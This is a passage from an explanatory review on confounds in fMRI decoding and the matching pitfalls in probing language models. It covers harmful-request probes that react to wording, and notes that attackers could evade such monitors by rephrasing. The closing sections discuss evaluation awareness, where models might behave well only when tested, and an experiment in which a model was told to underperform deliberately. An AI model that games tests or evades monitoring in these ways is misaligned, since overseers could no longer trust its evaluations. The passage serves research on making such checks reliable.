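A better solution is to keep the balanced design and hold out two runs at a time, one of each order. Even if noise leads the classifier to treat a high signal as A, it will get both trials wrong in the run that starts with A and both right in the run that starts with B, so accuracy in the example is always exactly 50%.

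### Running the same analysis on other data

A researcher who got 0% might check whether reaction times explain the result. Suppose people took 100 milliseconds on first trials and 200 on second trials. A t-test on these times would find no difference between A and B, even though the times follow the same pattern as the brain signal.

Görgen and colleagues therefore propose running the classifier used for the brain data on the reaction times, with the same folds. They also recommend running it on the experimental design variables and on random numbers.

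| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy if all is well | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The condition itself, coded as 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Number of the run | 50% | 50% |
| Position of the trial in the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction time | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers, averaged over many simulations | 50% | about 50% |

The researcher could have discovered the problem with trial position before scanning anyone, because only the reaction times require participants.

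If a classifier can predict the condition from reaction times, the researcher still has to find out whether reaction time affects the brain region in question. Görgen and colleagues suggest correlating the results of this control analysis with those of the main analysis. They consider a correlation strong evidence that the confound matters, but they don't think the lack of one rules the confound out.

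They also constructed an example from real fMRI data, in which 17 people pressed a button with the left or right index finger. Each of the six runs contained 12 left presses and 3 right presses. To avoid giving the classifier unequal numbers of examples, they estimated one response pattern per button per run. The classifier still decoded the button in large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, which is too early for the blood response.

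The cause was a difference in noise. An average over 3 trials has twice the standard deviation of an average over 12, so the patterns for right presses varied more. A linear classifier can use this difference by placing its threshold to one side and labeling everything beyond it "right". With one voxel, equal means and normally distributed noise, the best threshold gives an accuracy of about 58%. When Görgen and colleagues used 12 presses of each button, no cluster of voxels in the first two seconds remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

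*Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway* checked for a similar effect in visual cortex. It subtracted each condition's average pattern and then ran the classifier again. The subtraction made the averages equal but preserved differences in how the noise varied across voxels, so any remaining success must come from the noise.

A control analysis can also relabel the same brain data. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior during outcome devaluation*, four geometric shapes led to a picture of a house and four others to a picture of a face. A classifier meant to detect which picture people expected could have been distinguishing the shapes instead. The researchers therefore regrouped the trials so that houses and faces, left and right responses, and high and low rewards occurred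 equally often in both groups. Only the shapes differed between the groups, so above-chance accuracy would show that the classifier could distinguish them.

### Discarding people or trials

Researchers often discover a confound after collecting the data, when they can no longer balance it by design. They can still discard people or trials until the confound no longer differs between the conditions.

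Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested this on structural brain scans, which record anatomy instead of activity. They decoded gender in 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confound. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when measured from grey matter and 0.65 when measured from white matter. A classifier given only brain size scored 0.81 and 0.78 on an accuracy measure where chance was 0.5. They wanted to know whether finer anatomical differences also predicted gender.

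To balance brain size between genders, they discarded people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender, even at a lenient threshold of p = 0.1. This left 117 of the 217 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter analysis. Accuracy rose in much of the grey-matter analysis, even though losing a useful cue and many training examples should have lowered it.

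Discarding people can have this effect if they are the hardest to classify. Balancing brain size mainly removes men with large brains and women with small ones. Suppose a voxel has higher values in men, but within each gender its value is lower in people with larger brains. Balancing then removes the men with the lowest values and the women with the highest, who are the people most easily mistaken for the other gender.

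Snoek and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data in which balancing raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded cases but only 20% of the retained ones. They chose this data set from 1,000 because it showed the largest increase, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how large the effect typically is. The classifier also did worse on the discarded people in the real scans.

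However, the higher accuracy is not necessarily false. In the voxel example, brain size hid some of the information about gender, and balancing revealed it. The classifier would do badly on the discarded people there too, so their misclassification does not prove that the accuracy is inflated. But the figure does not apply to people in general, because brain size and gender are related among them. For the real scans, the better evidence of inflation is that another way of controlling for brain size lowered accuracy on the same data.

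The study's 2018 preprint also criticized balancing before data collection, but that criticism seems too broad for many experiments. If researchers assign a blue cue to rule A in half the trials and to rule B in the other half, they discard no data, so they cannot be removing the difficult cases. The abstract of the published version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), criticizes only balancing after data collection.

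Some studies repeat the selection many times. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* balanced the direction of the response and the task rule by drawing 100 random subsets of trials and decoding each one. This makes the result depend less on which trials are chosen, but it would not remove a bias caused by certain combinations of conditions always losing more trials than others.

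### Subtracting the confound

Confound regression keeps all the data. For each voxel, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the signal *x* from the confound *c*, then keeps only the remainder:

*r* = *x* − (*a* + *bc*),

where *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line. Todd and colleagues proposed this remedy when they removed reaction time from their rule data. It assumes that the researcher has measured the confound accurately and that its effect on the signal is linear.

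In a classical analysis, researchers can control for a confound by adding it to the regression as another predictor. Snoek and colleagues point out that adding it to a classifier's inputs has the opposite effect, because the accuracy then includes whatever the confound contributes.

When Snoek and colleagues subtracted the effect of brain size using all 217 people at once, accuracy fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones. The cause is similar to the problem with the four runs. In an extreme case, the confound is identical to gender, and a voxel has values of 3 and 5 in two men and 6 and 10 in two women. The regression subtracts each gender's average, leaving −1 and +1 for the men and −2 and +2 for the women.

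If the man with +1 is held out, the remaining man has −1 and the women average 0, so a classifier that chooses the closer average will label the held-out man a woman. It makes the same mistake with all four people. The regression has forced the men and women to have equal averages across the whole data set, so if one person is above average, the others of that gender must be below it on average. In simulations of pure noise with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, Snoek and colleagues got an accuracy of 0%. The bias was weaker with fewer features or a confound less closely related to the target.

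Their solution is to estimate the regression within each fold, calculating *a* and *b* from the training data alone and then using them to correct both the training and test data. When the man whose value is 5 is held out, the corrected training data average exactly 0 for both genders, so the classifier has no difference to learn from. In the simulations of noise, this method brought accuracy back to chance at every strength of the confound. In the real scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but remained significantly above chance.

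The preprint concludes that regression within folds is the only method that appropriately controls for confounds. The published version is slightly more cautious, saying that it "appears to" do so. Results from this method are strong evidence that finer anatomy predicts gender beyond any linear effect of total brain size, but the method leaves any nonlinear effect in the data.

Snoek and colleagues also suggest that regression over the whole data set could explain why Todd's rule decoding disappeared after the correction while Woolgar's survived. This is possible, but the bias would have been small if reaction time was only weakly related to the rule within each person. Testing this explanation would require repeating Todd's analysis with the regression inside each fold.

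*Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency* applied the regression method of Snoek and colleagues to MEG, removing eight variables, including average luminance, from each sensor's signal. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes but not of tasks* instead added reaction time to the model that estimated the brain responses, then checked whether decoding accuracy had changed.

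The latter study also tried to decode the task from primary auditory cortex, which should contain no information about it. Above-chance accuracy there would suggest a fault in the procedure or a confound that affects the whole brain. Chance accuracy would be weaker evidence against a reaction-time confound, because reaction time can strongly affect frontal regions without affecting auditory cortex.

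### When subtraction adds information

Regressing out a confound within folds can still fail if the classifier is nonlinear. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that subtracting a confound can add information about it to features that previously contained none.

Suppose a feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 0, and the confound is whether a person is depressed. By chance, 51% of depressed people and 50% of the others answer yes. The regression subtracts 0.51 from the answers of depressed people and 0.50 from everyone else's.

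| Answer | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| No | −0.51 | −0.50 |

Before the correction, the answer was almost unrelated to depression. Afterwards, each of the four values belongs to only one group, so a decision tree, which sorts data with a series of thresholds, can identify every depressed person. If depression is related to the diagnosis the researcher wants to predict, the tree can use this information to predict the diagnosis too. Hamdan and colleagues think linear classifiers are unlikely to use such tiny differences, and found no evidence of this kind of leakage with linear methods.

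They tested the idea on ten standard data sets by treating the target itself as the confound. Removing the target should have made prediction harder, but decision trees improved on eight of the ten data sets. Random forests, which combine many trees, and a type of neural network each improved on seven. When the confound was only partly correlated with the target, they found signs of leakage in five data sets.

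They shuffled each feature across people before subtracting the confound, to check whether the correction had added information or revealed information already there. Shuffled features cannot predict the target, so any successful prediction must come from the correction. The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where chance is 0.5.

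| | Real features | Shuffled features |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, no correction | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Bank customers, target subtracted | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Diagnosis of ADHD from speech, no correction | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosis of ADHD from speech, depression score subtracted | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The speech data came from 126 people, with 6,016 features each. The result with shuffled features shows that leakage could account for most of the apparent improvement from 0.71 to 0.91, so the increase does not prove that depression had been masking the signs of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

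Here the likely cause was that the speech features were not normally distributed. They were continuous, so their values had not split into groups as in the yes-or-no example. Subtracting an average shifts a whole distribution, and if the distributions in two groups have different shapes, the shift can separate parts that previously overlapped. In a simulation with 100 features of pure noise, subtracting the target allowed a random forest to predict it when the features were skewed but not when they were normally distributed. The effect grew with the number of features.

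None of these data came from fMRI. The danger seems small for linear classifiers, which most of the decoding studies described so far used, but it is more serious for studies that combine many voxels or connections with a nonlinear method. Shuffling is a useful check but can miss the problem. In one simulation, the leak depended on how the feature and the confound varied together, so shuffling removed the leak it was meant to detect.

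### Whether to remove the variable at all

All of these methods aim to remove the confound, but whether a variable is a confound depends on the research question. Snoek and colleagues write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". For example, someone who studies schizophrenia may want to remove the effects of substance abuse, while someone who studies substance abuse may want to do the reverse.

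The right analysis also depends on what causes what. In a study of task rules, reaction time can have at least three causal roles.

Reaction time may be a separate cause of the signal. Suppose rule B requires an awkward finger movement, so people respond more slowly, and a brain region stays active until they respond. Anything else that delayed the response would have the same effect on the region. In this case, removing reaction time corrects an error, because the rule affects the region only through the delay.

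Reaction time may instead be a consequence of the process under study. If the region represents the rule and its activity determines how quickly the person can respond, removing reaction time also removes part of the effect of interest. Suppose the two rules produce signals that differ by one standard deviation, so that a classifier is 69% accurate. If the signal determines half of the variance in reaction time and unrelated noise determines the rest, subtracting the part of the signal that reaction time predicts lowers accuracy to 63%. If the signal determined reaction time completely, accuracy would fall to 50%, even though the region represented the rule.

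Reaction time may also depend on both the rule and the signal, even though the rule does not affect the signal. Suppose the region's activity reflects alertness, which is on average the same under both rules. People respond more slowly when they are less alert or have to use rule B. If a rule A trial and a rule B trial have the same reaction time, the person was probably more alert on the B trial, because greater alertness would offset the slowing from rule B. Controlling for reaction time therefore creates a difference between the rules in a region that had none.

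This is known as collider bias, and it can be large. Suppose rule B slows people as much as a drop in alertness of one standard deviation does, and all other influences on reaction time have half the standard deviation of alertness. The correction then raises a classifier's accuracy from chance to 76%. Estimating the regression within each fold would not prevent this, because the correction creates the same difference in the training data and the test data. Hamdan and colleagues distinguish this bias from their own finding, which does not require the confound to be an effect of anything.

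Correcting for reaction time is conservative, as researchers sometimes say, if reaction time is a consequence of the rule code. The correction can then only make them miss a real effect, so decoding that survives it would be convincing. The correction is not conservative in the case of alertness, where decoding after the correction is a false positive.

Correlations between rule, signal and reaction time may not be enough to tell these cases apart, but an experiment that changes reaction time directly can help. The researcher can make people wait for a cue before responding, vary the wait at random, and check whether the region's signal changes with the delay when the rule stays the same. If it does, response delay affects the signal and is worth removing. If it does not, a correlation between signal and reaction time in the original task is more likely to mean that the signal, or something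 related to it, influences response speed.

### Testing the classifier on different stimuli or tasks

Researchers can check for the influence of a suspected confound without correcting the data by training a classifier in one situation and testing it in another where the confound is absent or reversed. The test with rings and wedges in V1 worked this way. This method doesn't require a model of how the confound affects the signal, so it doesn't assume that the effect is linear.

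*Neural representations of the content and production of human vocalization* used a simple version of this approach with MEG. On-screen cues showed people what to do, and the researchers counterbalanced the cues' appearance and meaning. But the trials came in blocks, so slow changes in the recordings could have shifted the brain patterns for the cues in different ways, and a classifier could have relied on those shifts instead of information about the task. The researchers therefore also trained the classifier on one session and tested it on another, where the same shifts should not recur.

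Successful generalization to a new situation is evidence against a confound only if the confound doesn't carry over to that situation. If rule B is harder to apply to pictures of shapes, it may also be harder to apply to written words. A classifier that detects effort would then generalize from shapes to words as well as one that detects the rule.

A failure to generalize from shapes to words is also ambiguous. The classifier may have relied on the confound, or the region may represent the rule in a way that depends on the stimuli. For instance, neurons that respond to the combination of a circle and a left button press could distinguish the rules for shapes but not for words.

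A change in overall signal strength can also make the classifier fail. Suppose rule A produces a response of 12 and rule B a response of 8, so the classifier puts its threshold at 10. If the new stimuli are brighter and add 5 to every response, A produces 17 and B produces 13. The classifier then labels everything A and is right half the time, although the two responses still differ by 4. Researchers can check for this by looking at the classifier's scores before it applies the threshold.

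The classifier may fail even if the rule code is identical in both situations, because it learned to rely mostly on the confound. Suppose one voxel contains a rule code that separates the rules by one standard deviation, and another contains a confound that separates them by two. With independent noise, the best classifier gives the second voxel twice the weight of the first.

| Confound in the test data | Expected accuracy |
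|---|---|
| Same as in training | 87% |
| Absent | 59% |
| Reversed | 25% |

A classifier using only the rule code could reach 69% accuracy, but this one cannot because its weights were fitted to the training data. Its 25% accuracy shows that the confound dominated its decisions, not that the region lacks a rule code. The same caution applies to the below-chance accuracy with rings and wedges.

To find out whether the new data contain any information about the rules, researchers can train and test a second classifier within the new situation. If it succeeds where the original classifier failed, the region distinguishes the rules there, but by a different pattern or with different weights. Researchers can also train a single classifier on both situations, with the confound favouring rule A in half of the data and rule B in the other half. The confound then has no consistent direction, so the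 classifier in the example should give it no weight and reach about 69%. As with the four runs, both directions have to occur equally often in every training set, not only in the experiment as a whole.

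## The same errors in probes of artificial neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also train classifiers, called probes, on internal activity. A probe predicts a property of the input from the network's activations, the numbers its units take on while processing that input. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines probes as supervised models that relate features of interest to activity patterns in biological or artificial networks, and says that neuroscience paved the way for them. Probing has the same weakness as fMRI decoding, because a probe can use any consistent difference between two kinds of input.

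Most recent studies probe language models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a series of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. To test whether the model represents the harmfulness of a request, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through it, records the 4,096 numbers for the last token of each prompt at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them. The numbers correspond to voxel responses in fMRI decoding, and each prompt to a trial.

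Developers also use probes to detect attacks on a running model. If a probe relies on a confound such as wording, attackers may be able to evade it by changing their wording.

### A word that gives the answer away

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the word "kill" occurs in 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A classifier that uses only this word labels 800 prompts of each kind correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Cross-validation gives about the same figure, because the word is about equally informative in every fold. Accuracy falls to 50% in a new collection where the word occurs in half of the prompts of each kind, and to 20% in one where it occurs in 20% of the harmful prompts and 80% of the harmless ones.

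A handful of such words is enough for near-perfect accuracy. For example, nine words might each occur in 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, independently of one another within each group. A classifier that labels a prompt harmful if it contains at least five of them would then be right 98% of the time.

A surface cue of this kind resembles vignetting in V1, and the other errors in fMRI decoding have counterparts too.

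| Source of the error | In fMRI decoding | In probing |
|---|---|---|
| An unintended feature of the stimulus | Edge of a grating | A word, or a layout such as multiple choice |
| Different demands on processing | Reaction time | Length or difficulty of the input |
| Overlap between training and test data | Images from the same block | Prompts from the same template or data set |

Prompt length is easier to control for than reaction time, which may result from the neural code under study. It is fixed before the network processes the prompt, so it cannot result from anything the network represents, and researchers can match prompts for length in advance. Difficulty is harder to match because researchers cannot simply count it.

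### Early controls

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reveals something about the network or has just learned the task. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot represent tags that the researchers made up after it was trained, so a probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

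| Probe | Accuracy with real tags | Accuracy with random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the second could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorizing words. Testing on new sentences does not prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

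*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorize the vocabulary. A high score on the control task therefore shows that a probe can memorize, not that it did so with the real tags. Researchers still use the method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to measure how well probes could decode 12 linguistic properties as two models were trained.

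A control with random labels cannot show which of several real features a probe relies on. Farquhar et al. (2023) showed, for example, that a method meant to find a model's knowledge instead found other prominent features of the prompt.

### Probes for harmful requests

Several groups had reported that probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether these probes detect harmfulness or patterns in the wording. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each probe, they combined one set of harmful prompts with one set of harmless prompts, trained the probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was above 98%.

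They then tested the probes on other data sets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Test data | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | 99–100% | 99% |
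| Dolly (all harmless) | 79–88% | 89–95% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 11–31% | 0–8% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12–43% | 0–15% |

The probes labelled most of the unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether they were or not. This may be because Alpaca consists of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. AdvBench is also written largely as instructions, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would do very well on the training sources but label AdvBench harmless.

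Wang and colleagues next replaced the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which had no access to a language model and only counted words and short sequences of words. On prompts from the training sources, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone can therefore sort these data sets, so although this does not show that the probes used vocabulary, their high accuracy is no evidence that they detect anything beyond it.

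To test that more directly, they had GPT-4o, another language model, replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer for these "cleaned" prompts is always "harmless". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove the phrasing typical of the harmful data set. The table shows the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training data.

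| Model | Original data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three-quarters or more of the cleaned prompts harmful, although nothing harmful was left in them. Their accuracy ranged from 8% to 37% across the four data sets that Wang and colleagues cleaned. The phrasing of the harmful data set was therefore enough to trigger the probes. Violent vocabulary also led to false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

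Accuracy could have recovered after paraphrasing only because these probes tended to label unfamiliar prompts harmless, and a paraphrased prompt is less familiar than a cleaned one. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would be a better test, because a probe that still labelled them harmful would have to be using something besides the phrasing.

The cleaned prompts are also a little strange. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and it is unclear how a probe should classify nonsense. But unusual text seems unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, since the probes usually labelled unfamiliar prompts harmless but labelled these harmful.

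Wang and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether prompts were harmful. Three models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in two harmless and two harmful data sets. The probes' failure therefore shows that they learned something other than harmfulness from the training data, not that the models cannot distinguish harmful requests.

### Leaving out whole data sets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of sources, so the probe could easily learn what distinguishes those sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, used 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or documents.

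He measured performance by the probability that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (the AUC, for which chance is 0.5). For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when he left out one whole data set at a time. Across four models, the difference between the two methods ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. This difference resembles the one between splitting fMRI images at random and holding out whole blocks, because prompts from one data set share templates, topics and style.

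Leakage was only part of the problem. After Fomin merged two similar data sets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could classify prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognizing their source. An fMRI study would have a similar confound if it scanned all patients at one site and all healthy people at another. A classifier could identify a prompt's data set from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy. But the gap was also large among data sets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the data sets with only one kind cannot fully explain it.

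Fomin tried to remove information about the source data set from the activations, much as fMRI researchers subtract a confound. He removed the 16 directions that best predicted the source, then trained new probes. Average accuracy on left-out data sets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one data set and fell by 34 on another. This suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about harmfulness, so removing one damages the other.

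Fomin also broke the activations into sparse features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than single units, and found 14 whose usefulness depended on a particular data set. Removing them all lowered the AUC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. He therefore does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Performance can also differ between data sets without any shortcut, for example because an unfamiliar kind of attack is harder to recognize.

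An AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar data sets is still far above chance. These probes did much better than those of Wang and colleagues, probably in part because training on many sources made any one source's quirks less useful. The choice of measure also affects the results. When HarmBench was left out of training, Fomin's probe detected only 43% of its prompts at a fixed threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for HarmBench with the same model. The two studies used different collections of prompts, but the results suggest that a probe can rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well even when its threshold is in the wrong place. So the near-zero scores in the study by Wang and colleagues may exaggerate how much information the probes had lost.

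David and Fomin also improved generalization by following the user's prompt with a short text that asked the model to classify it, then applying the probe at the end of that text. When they left out one data set at a time, this raised the average AUC by up to about 0.04. For HarmBench, the AUC with Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The gain was largest where the original probe was weakest. The improvement fits the earlier finding that models can recognize harmful prompts when asked.

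The added text worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin infer that the gain does not depend on attack-related words. That is true of words in the added text, but the probe may still rely on the vocabulary of the user's prompt. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

### Telling a test from real use

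If a language model behaved well only when tested, safety tests would be misleading. Researchers have therefore trained probes to find out whether models internally distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The obvious confound is format, because tests often consist of multiple-choice questions or neatly stated problems, while real users write more freely.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed each probe as the difference between Llama-3.3-70B's average activations for test and real-use contexts. Their chosen probe had an AUC of 0.816 on a separate set of prompts. They compared it with simpler ways of telling test contexts from real-use ones.

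| Classifier | AUC (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction in the activations | 0.517 |

The probe clearly passed the test for length. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, which is a form of double dipping. But the probe's advantage over the simple cues was more than 0.2, which is probably too large for double dipping to explain.

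Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation instead of spurious correlations. Their controls do not support such a broad conclusion. Comparing the probe with a random direction tests whether it performs better than chance, but like shuffling labels in fMRI, it does not rule out a confound. Counting special characters captures little of what makes a prompt look like a test. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that mathematical questions from real users produced test-like activations.

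Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its context (test or real use). She took test prompts from three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and real-use prompts from conversations that users had shared. The benchmark prompts were originally about twice as long (a median of 248 characters against 113), so she selected real-use prompts with a similar distribution of lengths. She then had a language model rewrite suitable real-use prompts as benchmark questions. For tests in a casual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational reasoning benchmark.

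She trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and casual real-use prompts. She trained another on all four kinds of prompt, so that a prompt's format no longer predicted its label. The table shows how often each probe of Llama-3.1-8B labelled a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
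| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on the format of the prompt. Rewriting real-use prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was picking up layout rather than style. The test with rings and wedges in V1 used the same logic.

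The other probe's success is less convincing. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to recognize their sources. All the real-use prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection. Fomin's results show how easily a probe can identify a source. A fair evaluation would use tests and conversations from sources absent from training.

The correct label is also unclear for two of the groups. The opening line of a casual dialogue contains little to indicate that it comes from a benchmark, so "real use" would be a reasonable label. A person who received a question with four lettered options would probably suspect a test, even if a real user had originally asked it. If a model infers from the format that it is being tested, a probe that correctly detects this inference will label the rewritten prompts as tests. The experiment shows that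 the standard probe depends on format, but it cannot show whether the model treats format as a sign of being tested.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the format constant and varying other evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly did this with a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair described the same task and were similar in style, length and topic, but one presented the task as a user's request and the other explicitly mentioned a benchmark or test. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. However, it might detect words such as "benchmark" rather than an inference that the model is being tested, much as a probe for harmful requests may react to the word "kill".

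### Where the comparison with fMRI breaks down

Artificial neural networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can observe and manipulate every part of them perfectly. For this reason, Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should try out their methods on these networks.

Network activations can be read without measurement noise and without pooling neurons into voxels. The long dispute over whether fMRI decoders detect orientation columns, which are finer than voxels, therefore has no direct counterpart in probing. A failure to decode is also more informative than in fMRI because the probe has access to every unit. Either the information is absent, the probe is too simple to use it, or the probe had too little training data.

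But the lack of scanner noise makes confounds more dangerous, because small cues are easier to decode. Suppose a cue changes a response by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A classifier using that response alone would reach 52% accuracy, which an fMRI study would probably miss. With a tenth of the noise, accuracy would be 69%, and with a hundredth it would be almost 100%. Activations still vary because prompts differ, so real cues do not become perfectly decodable.

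Researchers can also generate as many inputs as they need for a network, whereas a person in a scanner can view only a limited number of gratings. Devbunova could rewrite hundreds of prompts and test every version. But rewriting can introduce new confounds. Some of her rewritten questions accidentally contained answers. Before she removed them, the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, compared with 94 to 95% afterwards.

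The greatest advantage of studying artificial networks is that researchers can alter them and observe the effect. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this to compare the features that contribute to a probe's score with those that determine the model's next token. When they removed features from Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a probe for toxic language but not to the next token, the average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but hardly affected the probe's score.

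The drop in the probe's score is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen those features for their influence on the probe. The unchanged output shows that a probe can detect something real that has no effect on the network's next token, although it might still affect later ones. The result was less clear for a probe of truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

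Such experiments can test for representation in the stricter sense, which requires that the system use the information. Nguyen and colleagues tried one with their evaluation probe. They instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction during processing recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model's behaviour clearly depended on the prompt's description of its situation, but the experiment gave no sign that it depended on the probe's direction. Nguyen and colleagues tried only a few strengths of intervention, so a stronger one might have worked.
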